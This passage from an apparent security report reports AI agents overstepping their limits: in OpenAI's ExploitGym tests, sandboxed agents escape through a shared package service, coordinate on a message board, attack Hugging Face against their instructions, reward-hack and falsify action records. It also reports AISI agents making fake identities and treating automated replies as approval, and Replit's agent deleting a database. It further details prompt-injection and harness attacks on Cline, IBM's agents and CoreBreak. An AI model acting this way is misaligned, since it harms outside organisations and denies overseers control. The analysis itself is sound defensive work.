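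No known attack on a real system has used CoreBreak. The Hacker News found that the vendors' advisories did not address whether one had. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) showed in early August that CISA had not listed the AWS flaw as exploited. Ingber and Ivgi sent their demonstration code to the vendors and have not published it. This is reassuring, but such an attack might be hard to notice afterwards, because the harness would have run a permitted tool in the usual way.

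### Why refusals and filters could not act

In the AWS attack, the harness never called the model, so the model could not refuse. Forbidding the action in the developer's system prompt would have had no effect, because a system prompt affects only the model. Content filters on the model's inputs and outputs would not have stopped the attack either. The attacks on Langflow and Drift also did not go through a model.

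Not every defence outside the model would have worked. Google's approval step was outside the model, but the attacker could forge the approval. The fixes that AWS, Google and Vercel adopted all stop the harness from accepting a tool call or an approval just because it is correctly formatted. This is close to the complete mediation that the systems-security researchers recommend. CoreBreak is better evidence for their position than their own eleven examples, because a perfect model would also have stopped those.

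CoreBreak is also the only one of these cases that passes the replacement test from the discussion of Drift, because if an ordinary program replaced the agent, there would be no model's decision to forge. But CoreBreak has no known victims, while the Drift theft, which has the least to do with AI, has hundreds. These cases therefore don't show that flaws peculiar to agents are already causing great harm.

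### The two test questions

A perfect model would not have prevented the Drift theft, because the thieves used the tokens directly. Correct software would have prevented it by keeping the credentials secret, but the GitHub break-in has not been explained, so it is hard to say which safeguard failed first. Salesloft's customers could not have protected the tokens, but they could have limited the damage by giving Drift access to fewer records and keeping passwords out of support cases.

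A perfect model would not have prevented the Langflow attacks or made the LangGraph attack impossible. Correct software would have stopped both, but a fix protects only the servers whose operators install it. The attacker who mined cryptocurrency on VulnCheck's decoy used a flaw that had been public for about a year, presumably because enough real servers still had it.

A perfect model would not have stopped the CoreBreak attacks at AWS or Google. At Vercel it might occasionally have helped, if planted instructions had led the agent to install the malicious package, but a package can be malicious without any text meant for a model. Correct software would have prevented all the attacks. Strands is harder to judge because AWS and the researchers disagree about whose software has to be correct. If AWS is right, Strands works as documented, and any developer who lets outsiders write the agent's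 history is at fault.

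## Prompt injection that reached development systems

Unlike the CoreBreak attacks, a prompt injection works only if the model follows the planted text. Software development is exposed to these attacks because its agents read bug reports from strangers and often run on systems that hold source code and the credentials for publishing it.

### IBM's tests of two proprietary agents

A penetration test is an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses before a criminal does. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two that they carried out on closed-source agents at IBM Research in 2025. They found much the same weaknesses as in open-source projects, even though companies tend to review closed-source code more strictly.

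One of the products was an assistant that helped developers fix bugs in projects stored on GitHub. People report a bug there by opening an issue, a post that others can comment on. When a developer put a special tag on an issue, the assistant started the localization stage. One or more agents read the issue, its comments and a copy of the project's code, then suggested what to change and where. A judge module chose one of the suggestions, either by majority vote or with a language model, and the assistant posted it as a comment.

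If the developer had enabled the editing stage and applied another tag, agents turned the suggestion into new code. A model then picked the best version, and the assistant posted it as a comment or a pull request, a proposed change that a developer can accept or reject.

The researchers considered two kinds of attacker. A "contributor" can open issues on a project but can't change its code, and has to wait for an unsuspecting developer to apply the tag. An "owner" can change the code of at least one project that uses the assistant. Owners can put malicious files there, and might use them to attack other people's projects or the company that hosts the assistant.

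A contributor could mislead the assistant with a false bug report. The assistant compared the error messages in an issue with the project's code, and when they didn't match, it often relied on the issue. An attacker could invent an error and tell the assistant to alter its own copy of the code until it matched the error. The real project stayed the same, but the assistant based its proposed repair on the altered copy, so the repair might introduce a new flaw.

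Attackers could also refine an injection on a project of their own before using it on a more valuable one, because the assistant was open to the public and posted detailed comments even when an injection failed.

### Why approval and the command list failed

The assistant did nothing until a developer tagged the issue, but this did not guard against hidden instructions. According to Eykholt and colleagues, its makers said that by tagging an issue, users were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The researchers hid instructions inside a link with no visible text, so the developer saw blank space on the page while the assistant read the raw text. The developer could reject a pull request at the end, but by then the agents had already run their commands.

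Even when an issue contains no hidden text, approving it is a poor way to approve an agent's actions, because a developer can judge whether a bug report deserves attention but can hardly predict which commands the agent will run while investigating it.

The makers also restricted those commands to an allowlist of programs, which they drew up from the commands the assistant used most in benchmark tests. They left out programs they considered dangerous, such as the one that deletes files, and blocked some risky options of the programs they kept.

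Two of the permitted programs, one for finding files and one for editing text, have little-known features that start other programs. The makers had blocked one such feature and missed another. An attacker could also attach a forbidden command to a permitted one, because the filter didn't check for forbidden commands once it had found a match on the allowlist. The allowlist would have worked only if every program on it were harmless with every option, which is rarely true of general-purpose tools.

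The researchers used these gaps to get the assistant to connect to their own server, through which they could type commands. The assistant ran in a container, which should isolate software from the rest of a system, but this one could still reach internal resources, including cloud storage with copies of projects that used the assistant. A stranger who could only open an issue on one project might therefore have been able to read the private code of other projects.

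The makers had trusted their cloud infrastructure because it already hosted ordinary applications and had monitoring. But the monitoring did not catch the attack, because the agent's commands came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

The tests had some limits. The researchers attacked a separate copy of the assistant and had access to its code, though they say this access only saved time. The agents also used open-source models that the paper does not name, so another model might have resisted some of the planted text.

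### Code that ran without the model

The other product let customers build chatbot agents and publish them at a public web address. Customers could give an agent ready-made tools, including one that ran Python code, or write their own. The attacker here is a customer, so the attack is not a prompt injection.

When the researchers asked for code that would open a connection to an outside server, the model noted that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A better model might have refused, but that would have made little difference because the page for building custom tools had a debug interface that let customers run their code with any input and without the model.

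The product was meant to run customers' code, so the flaw was in what that code could reach. The container did not limit outside connections. It held security certificates and the addresses of internal services, and files stayed in its storage between sessions, so one customer might have found another's data. Eykholt and colleagues report that the platform imposed few restrictions because its makers saw it as a playground and expected customers to add safeguards before using an agent in production. Even if those safeguards protected customers' own agents, they could not protect the platform from a malicious customer.

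### Has agent security improved?

To find out whether agents had become safer since the tests, the IBM team also reviewed the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people use through apps such as WhatsApp and that can run commands on their computers. The team did not retest the two products, but it argued that OpenClaw was relevant because makers of proprietary agents often copy influential open-source ones or take ideas from them.

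OpenClaw had many more defences than the products from 2025. It could run tools in sandboxes, check add-ons for malicious code, and restrict who could talk to it in a group chat. But by default its main session ran outside any sandbox, with the user's full privileges. Since OpenClaw could also access its own code and settings, planted text could in theory lead it to switch off its protections. Eykholt and colleagues regard this as inherent in letting an agent act as its user, so a patch would not remove it.

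The added defences also make OpenClaw harder to set up safely. Its permission rules apply at several levels and override one another in complicated ways, so users may weaken a protection by accident. An automated audit can miss this mistake because the settings are valid, even though they don't match what the user wanted.

The developers of at least one prominent agent take prompt injection seriously and have built defences against it, but the agent's power still leaves it exposed. A review of one open-source program can't show whether proprietary agents have improved.

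### The flaw in Cline's issue sorter

Attackers eventually reached a real project that had a weakness much like the GitHub assistant's. Cline is an open-source coding agent that had announced 5 million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an automated job in which Claude read and sorted new GitHub issues. Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), explains that anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by opening an issue, and that Claude could run commands while handling it.

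Adnan Khan, a security researcher, noticed this within days. As he describes in *Clinejection*, the software pasted the title of each issue straight into Claude's instructions. He wrote a title that looked like an error message, with an instruction for Claude to install a helper program before continuing. The installation automatically ran a script inside the program, so Claude had no chance to inspect the script first.

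Cline had limited the sorting job's permissions on GitHub so that it could read the code and write to issues but not change the code. However, the job shared a cache, a store of saved files that speeds up later jobs, with another job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who could run code in the sorting job could replace those saved files. The nightly job would then load the attacker's files while it had access to the credentials for publishing Cline.

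The credentials used to publish Cline's nightly test versions could also publish normal releases, because the sites that distribute Cline tie a credential to a publisher or a package.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline. On 9 February he published his findings, and Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its publishing credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers download packages. According to Rizwan, the team checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one.

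The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for Cline. He passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked them all.

### What the attacker did

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only addition was an instruction to install OpenClaw. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the correct token. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites an estimate by the security company StepSecurity that version 2.3.0 was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. Automated systems download packages too, so fewer people were probably affected.

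The harm was small. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and the altered package installed it without starting its background service, as Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs pointed out in comments quoted by The Hacker News. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. The attack did not involve Cline's extensions for code editors, which account for much of its use. However, an attacker with the same token could have delivered malware to everyone who downloaded the package.

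Many accounts treat the whole chain as proven. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | What Khan demonstrated | What is known about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A planted issue makes Claude run code | It worked in every attempt on a copy of the project | No public confirmation |
| Poisoned files reach the nightly job | He explained the method but reported no test of it on Cline | Nightly jobs failed in a telltale way between 31 January and 3 February |
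| Publishing credentials leak | He did not try to take them | Somebody had a working npm token |
| An altered version goes out | He did not try | Somebody published one on 17 February |

Khan says it is unclear whether whoever poisoned the files got in through the issue sorter, though he considers it the most obvious route. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* more confidently attributes the attack to a bug hunter who found Khan's test on GitHub and used the injection before Khan published it. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have taken the token this way but does not identify a malicious issue.

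Prompt injection is the best explanation offered so far, and the timing fits. But the evidence that Cline's setup was vulnerable to prompt injection is stronger than the evidence that someone stole the token by using it on Claude.

### LiteLLM and the reported AI attacker

LiteLLM is a widely used program that lets an application send requests to models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. These versions searched computers for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, and sent what they found to the attacker. As far as anyone has reported, the attack did not require fooling a model.

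LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the company used when building its software. Aqua Security maintains Trivy, and its *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that attackers exploited a misconfigured build system in late February and took a powerful access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used those to publish a malicious version of Trivy, which stole credentials from the systems that ran it. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) also links the LiteLLM attack to this campaign.

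Some reports say an AI agent started these events. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes a GitHub account of that name that attacked at least seven projects between 21 February and 2 March. The account called itself an autonomous security research agent running Claude Opus 4.5. According to Sharma, it stole Trivy's token by submitting code that the build system ran with the project's own privileges.

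That part is probably wrong. In a blog post, Robert reproduces a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer built from GitHub's logs. The timeline dates the first unauthorised use of the token to 12:01 UTC on 27 February, about 15 hours before the bot opened its pull request. Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the security company Wiz, labels the claim false in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) and names a different account, MegaGame10418, as the thief. He quotes Aqua's finding that the bot behaved differently from whoever was behind the other events.

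Some doubt remains because Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* links that account to the bot's campaign. If the same people ran both, an AI agent may have helped with the planning. It is also uncertain how independent the bot was. Pillar Security thinks the bot very likely operated autonomously, while Datadog, one of its targets, reports only that it claimed to be an AI agent.

In either version of events, AI was at most the attacker. The build system ran a stranger's code because its maintainers had configured it badly, and an ordinary script could have exploited the same mistake.

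The extent of the damage is also disputed. LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but an alert from NHS Digital, a British health service body, gives times almost three hours apart. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), whose summary is labelled as AI-generated, reports that the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. Even if those figures are right, attackers may not have stolen or used every exposed credential.

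### What either remedy would have prevented

| Attack | With a perfect model | With correct software |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction takes over the GitHub assistant's server | Prevented | Prevented |
| A customer runs code through the debug interface | Still happens | Prevented |
| A planted issue leads to the theft of Cline's token, if that is how it happened | Prevented | Prevented |
| Stolen credentials lead to malicious versions of LiteLLM | Still happens | Prevented |

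Correct software around the GitHub assistant would have kept the attacker away from the server and other people's projects, but it would not have stopped the assistant from proposing a bad repair, because proposing repairs was its job. A perfect model would have ignored instructions in the issue, but a believable false report without instructions might still have misled it, and a developer would then have had to catch the mistake in review.

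Cline could have stopped the attack by denying Claude the ability to run commands, keeping saved files out of the publishing jobs, or using separate credentials for test versions. Even after the theft, deleting the right token would have prevented the release on 17 February.

### Which remedy was cheaper and more certain?

The software fixes took Cline very little work. It removed the issue sorter in half an hour, but then had to sort issues by hand. Khan had suggested changes that would have kept the automation, such as letting Claude read files and use only the few GitHub commands it needed. Each release job takes a few minutes longer without saved files.

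Cline had already set up a safer way to publish on npm, in which the registry checks that a release comes from the project's approved process. Plate (2026) infers that the attacker bypassed this check with a long-lived token. Cline has since stopped using such tokens for npm and now tests whether a revoked credential still works. Aqua had made a similar mistake by replacing only some of Trivy's credentials. In both cases, a more careful clean-up would have stopped the later attack, whatever had caused the original theft.

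By contrast, Cline could not make Claude more robust. It could only choose another model, and it would have had trouble knowing whether that model was robust enough.

One episode in the bot's campaign suggests that a different model might have helped. The bot replaced the instruction file of a project called ambient-code with text telling an automated reviewer to change the project's files and post a fake approval. Sharma reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the attack both times and warned the maintainers. In Khan's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 had followed the planted text every time. The texts and tasks differed and the bot tried only twice, so this is not a fair comparison of the two models.

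The ambient-code project had also limited Claude to a handful of commands for reading and commenting on GitHub. Those limits would have kept it from changing files if it had been fooled. But Claude was allowed to post comments, so the limits apparently would not have prevented the fake approval, and the project depended on the model to resist that part of the attack.

Securing the GitHub assistant through better software would have been harder for its makers, because an agent that investigates bugs has to run some commands. They could have kept adding to the list of forbidden options, but they would have had to anticipate every trick before an attacker found it. A container that could reach only one project and a few approved addresses would have limited the damage from any trick, including unknown ones. Eykholt and colleagues recommend this kind of isolation, and they want researchers to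 supply ready-made sandboxes because most developers are not experts in securing agents.

Software fixes can fail too. After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger checks. According to the company's incident reports, the new process still built, signed and published another malicious version on 21 October (LiteLLM, 2026). The company says the attacker had to defeat several independent controls, which is harder than using one stolen password.

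None of this suggests that work on jailbreaks took the place of the fixes. Eykholt and colleagues complain that developers often leave security to the model or to users. But when they asked the two development teams about their protections, they report that the teams listed user approval, command filters and existing infrastructure, and didn't mention the model's training. Cline had a detailed description of its flaw for 39 days and didn't act on it. It later called this unacceptable and blamed its handling of security reports.

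## Agents that attacked outside systems during tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, while looking for a way to pass the test. OpenAI had asked them to attack practice programs in a closed test environment. No user had jailbroken the agents, and no outsider had planted instructions for them to find.

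### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company reduced the models' safeguards to see how capable the models were without them. It switched off the classifiers that block hacking requests from customers, and left out the system prompts and automatic reviews that its products use. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and describes as comparable in scale to its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. The others ran on Sol.

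OpenAI therefore relied on isolation to keep the agents away from outside systems. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet connection, but the sandboxes could reach a shared service that supplied software packages, and many sandboxes used the same credential for it. The agents used this service to leave each other messages and, from 8 July, to reach the internet through a previously unknown flaw. They then found credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

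OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour over six days at its offices. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Sol made mistakes, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them about an attack it had taken part in. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

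### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym, but they advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the package service. Staff investigated and found that agents had gained administrator control of the service.

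OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the flaw the agents had used and resumed its security tests on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on.

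Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after a separate alert about activity on its systems. The failure was therefore partly technical and partly a failure to respond, because an isolated test is safe only if somebody stops it when the isolation fails.

### Why the agents attacked

Both reports trace the attack to tasks that had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its practice programs cannot be exploited through the flaw the agent is told to use. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The company had also given some agents far more time than its public products allow, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the attack.

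The reports differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find solutions online, and Fortune (2026) had earlier described them as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers. METR concludes that they mainly sought information about the scorer, the program that would mark their work. METR's explanation fits better, because within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the data that would count as a correct answer. They kept looking because they assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained that data. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody.

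The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw. METR found that agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, then joined the attack because it might help the other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

OpenAI thinks its training encouraged this. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the page had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and earned a reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a task's reward in a way its designers did not intend. In a later review, OpenAI found that in at least one of the training runs behind the internal model, agents probed their surroundings this way more often as training went on.

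### Tests that were connected to the internet

In other test incidents, the agents could already reach real organisations' systems without escaping the test environment. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its security evaluations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) attributes the access to a misconfiguration that left a third party's test environment connected to the open internet.

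Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, made a similar mistake. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Irregular accidentally gave OpenAI's models internet access, and the models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company they were supposed to attack. The models may have confused the two. If so, they differed from the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which recorded that they were exceeding their instructions.

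Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in a test where seven models made 122 attempts to break into simulated networks, according to its incident report. OpenAI says AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the cyber classifiers on OpenAI's model. Axios reports 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents created fake GitHub identities, planted prompt injections and sent deceptive emails to real people. The researchers trace all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so they are not 19 separate kinds of failure.

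The agents' instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI thinks this may have contributed to the attacks. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had combined open internet access with disabled classifiers.

AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. On 1 October, AISI published an update on security changes to its evaluations and the work still to do. OpenAI had more to fix, because its agents had got past barriers meant to contain them. It removed the package service from the affected research environment and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. It has also expanded automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. If staff cannot show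 within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

### Can isolation hold a capable agent?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the Hugging Face attack as a case of incomplete enforcement. OpenAI had blocked direct connections, but the package service could still make requests to the internet on an agent's behalf. The service also let supposedly isolated agents write things that others could read. The paper argues that isolation must also cover shared services and indirect routes, and that these failures do not show isolation cannot work.

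The message board supports their reading. Agents set it up with only the basic permissions for installing packages and did not need an unknown flaw. A service that kept each agent's activity separate would have made it much harder for them to share credentials and attack methods.

The opposing argument is that a capable enough agent will eventually find a weakness in whatever confines it, so developers must also secure the agent's conduct. The way the agents reached the internet is better evidence for this argument. OpenAI closed one route, and agents soon found another through a flaw that the software's developer did not know about. A company cannot configure its systems against flaws that nobody has discovered, although it can add several independent barriers.

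The systems researchers point out that tightening a security policy can only reduce what an agent is allowed to do, provided the software enforces the policy correctly. The objection is that a stricter rule does not help if the agent can defeat the program that enforces it. The researchers accept that such programs are hard to build, particularly when isolation depends on large, general-purpose services.

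Newer models may be harder to contain. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI had OpenAI's models attack a well-protected simulated company network with no deliberately planted route in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of their target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network had no human defenders, an important Windows protection was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Breaking into a network is different from escaping a sandbox, but both depend on finding weaknesses in software meant to restrict the agent.

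Monitoring can fail too. METR found falsified records of the agents' actions in at least 96 transcripts. The falsifications it noticed were small, obvious experiments intended to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the altered results METR found in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the monitors used a different record.

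The July attack does not settle whether isolation can hold future agents, because OpenAI had left an obvious gap and continued testing after several warnings. But it gives developers a reason to work on how agents behave as well, since an agent that doesn't look for a way out won't find the flaws its developers missed.

### Astra and Sol in the same simulation

AISI's later tests suggest that models can behave quite differently in similar settings. In September 2026, AISI reported on a simulation in which agents could go outside their task and carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities, posted comments disputing accurate security reviews, and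 delivered malicious code to simulated open-source projects.

AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the test had no connection to the real internet, and that Astra proposed its attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts. Astra still occasionally attacked other systems when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

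Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have stopped some of these attacks. Astra never received a clear refusal in the test, so the 29.2% figure doesn't measure how often it would attack after one.

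The gap between the models may also reflect skill. AISI's figures count only completed attacks, so a model that tries and fails scores the same as one that never tries. Results on the hardened network suggest that Astra is the better hacker. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often, which suggests that skill doesn't explain the whole gap. AISI's main reservation is that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is in a simulation.

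OpenAI reports that in its tests of web browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions, and significantly more robust to prompt injection. Both sets of results could be right, because a model can behave well at office work and badly in a hacking exercise. OpenAI cautions in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

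A model's instructions and harness also affect how often it attacks outside systems. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often models compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the harness and system prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. METR's report did not independently confirm this result or examine OpenAI's planned fixes.

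### Why this is not a jailbreak problem

Jailbreak research is mostly about refusals, but in these tests the developers wanted the models to hack rather than refuse. The agents' fault was attacking systems they did not have permission to attack. Better resistance to jailbreaks would not correct that, and Astra's results suggest that a model can become more robust to planted text while carrying out more unrequested attacks.

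Some of the same defences would still have helped. OpenAI says its production classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. But they would have flagged it because it was hacking, whether or not the target was authorised. A security firm that tests its clients' networks with an agent needs one that can attack those networks without attacking any others.

Besides jailbreaks and integration, developers therefore need to study whether agents stay within their assignments when nobody is trying to manipulate them, including when a task is impossible. Much of that work concerns training and test design, so a research budget divided only between refusals and access controls would miss it.

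### The two test questions

A model that resisted all manipulation would still have caused trouble for OpenAI, because the first agents started looking for ways to cheat without anyone urging them to. But that resistance might have kept the attack much smaller, since many of the agents joined after reading messages from others. A stranger's message urging an attack on another company is much like a planted instruction. To prevent the attack entirely, the model would also have needed to respect the limits of its task when no one was trying to trick it, which is a stricter standard than resisting jailbreaks and prompt injection.

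If the software had worked correctly, it would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents would have had no shared place to write and no route to the internet. OpenAI could not have guaranteed in advance that the software was free of the flaws the agents found, but it could have given them a simpler package service and stopped the tests in June.

The agents in the incidents at Anthropic and Irregular were not manipulated either, so resistance to manipulation would not have prevented those incidents. Blocking the agents' internet access would have prevented them. AISI's agents needed some internet access to download tools, but limiting them to downloads from approved sites would probably have stopped them from creating accounts and sending emails.

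## What the incident counts can and cannot show

Individual cases cannot show how common each kind of failure is or which kind does the most damage. Several companies have published figures on these questions, some from samples in the hundreds of thousands, but the figures count very different things: confirmed losses, attempted attacks, risky or malicious components, and researchers' demonstrations. For example, an instruction planted on a web page counts as an attempt even if no agent reads it.

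### Confirmed losses

The most useful figures on losses come from IBM's annual Cost of a Data Breach report. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the study, and IBM sponsors it and analyses the results. The latest edition (IBM, 2026), released in July, covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces through which programs communicate) and cloud misconfigurations affecting AI, at 27% each.

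SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) uses IBM's figures to argue that jailbreaks are not the main way to attack AI systems. However, only about 120 organisations had an AI breach. If IBM calculated the 27% share for each of the two leading causes from that group, each cause accounts for only about 33 organisations. The categories are also broad, since an attacker could compromise an application by stealing its tokens, as in the Drift theft, or by planting text that manipulates its model.

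Every company in the study had suffered a breach of some kind, so the 20% is the share of breached companies that had an AI breach, not the share of all companies. The figure was 13% in the 2025 edition (IBM, 2025). Companies may have become worse at protecting AI since then, or may just be using more of it.

Failures in the systems around the model are the most frequent incidents, but attacks on the model itself cost more on average. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that the most expensive AI incidents were model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, at an average of $6.07 million, and prompt injection, at $5.89 million. The average for breaches of every kind was $4.99 million.

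Total harm depends on both the number of breaches and the cost of each. Breaches through applications, plug-ins and APIs made up 27% of AI breaches. If they cost the overall average of $4.99 million each, prompt injection would need to cause about 23% of AI breaches to do as much total damage. IBM's press release doesn't include a share for prompt injection, so the total damage from the two can't be compared.

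IBM also argues that the choice of model matters less than how a company secures it, because incident rates were similar for open-source AI and AI from outside vendors. This comparison groups AI by where it came from, so it does not show whether models that resist manipulation better suffer fewer breaches.

### The figure on missing access controls

According to IBM, 92% of organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI, down from 97% a year earlier. This figure is hard to interpret on its own, because many organisations without an AI breach also lacked such controls. Only 40% of organisations in the study reported using access controls on AI models and data.

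Combining the two figures gives a better comparison. About 360 of the 602 organisations had no access controls on AI, and about 110 of those (31%) had an AI breach. About 10 of the roughly 240 organisations with controls (4%) had one. This assumes IBM defined access controls the same way in both figures.

This large gap is the best statistical evidence here for system-level defences, but it does not prove that access controls would have prevented the breaches. A company that limits access to its models probably takes other precautions too, and one that has just had an AI breach is likely to decide that its controls were not "proper". IBM also sells data protection and access monitoring products, and advertises them beneath the article.

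A survey of breaches can also miss damage that no attacker caused. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with more than 1,200 executives' records during a code freeze, when nobody should have been changing the software. Neither a jailbreak nor a planted instruction caused the loss.

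### Instructions planted on web pages

Google's security staff searched Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month, to find out whether attackers were planting instructions for AI agents. They looked for common attack phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were harmless, including articles about prompt injection, so the researchers used Gemini, Google's own model, to assess each passage's purpose and whether it looked out of place. They then checked the results by hand.

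Much of what remained had aims other than theft. Some website owners wanted AI systems to change their tone, recommend a business or stay away. One page directed agents to another that sent them endless text. A small number of passages were meant to steal data, and others were meant to make agents delete every file on the user's computer, though Google thought the deletion instructions were unlikely to work. The researchers found no significant use of the advanced methods that others had published in 2025.

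When Google repeated the search on different versions of the archive, it found a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the counts, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The search also could not cover private email or most social media, and it would miss attacks that avoided the usual phrases.

Google has an interest in showing that it takes the threat seriously, and its post describes its work on defences, but it had little reason to understate the attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's search with one by the security company Forcepoint, whose findings support Google's. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected that organised attackers were sharing tools.

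### Attacks in customers' traffic

Check Point, the security company whose researchers found the LangGraph flaws, reports a much faster rise. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports that detections of long malicious inputs rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts the company observed. The company thinks indirect prompt injection is becoming more common, because long inputs are more typical of attacks through documents and agents.

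That inference rests on length, but a user can also paste in a long jailbreak. Detections can also rise because a company improves its detector or gains customers who use AI differently. In its press release, Check Point (2026) describes the increase as consistent with indirect injection becoming "a routine attack path", then presents its products for governing how agents handle prompts and tools.

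The two companies' findings are compatible. Google's comparison ended in February, before the period Check Point describes, and Google searched public pages rather than customers' traffic.

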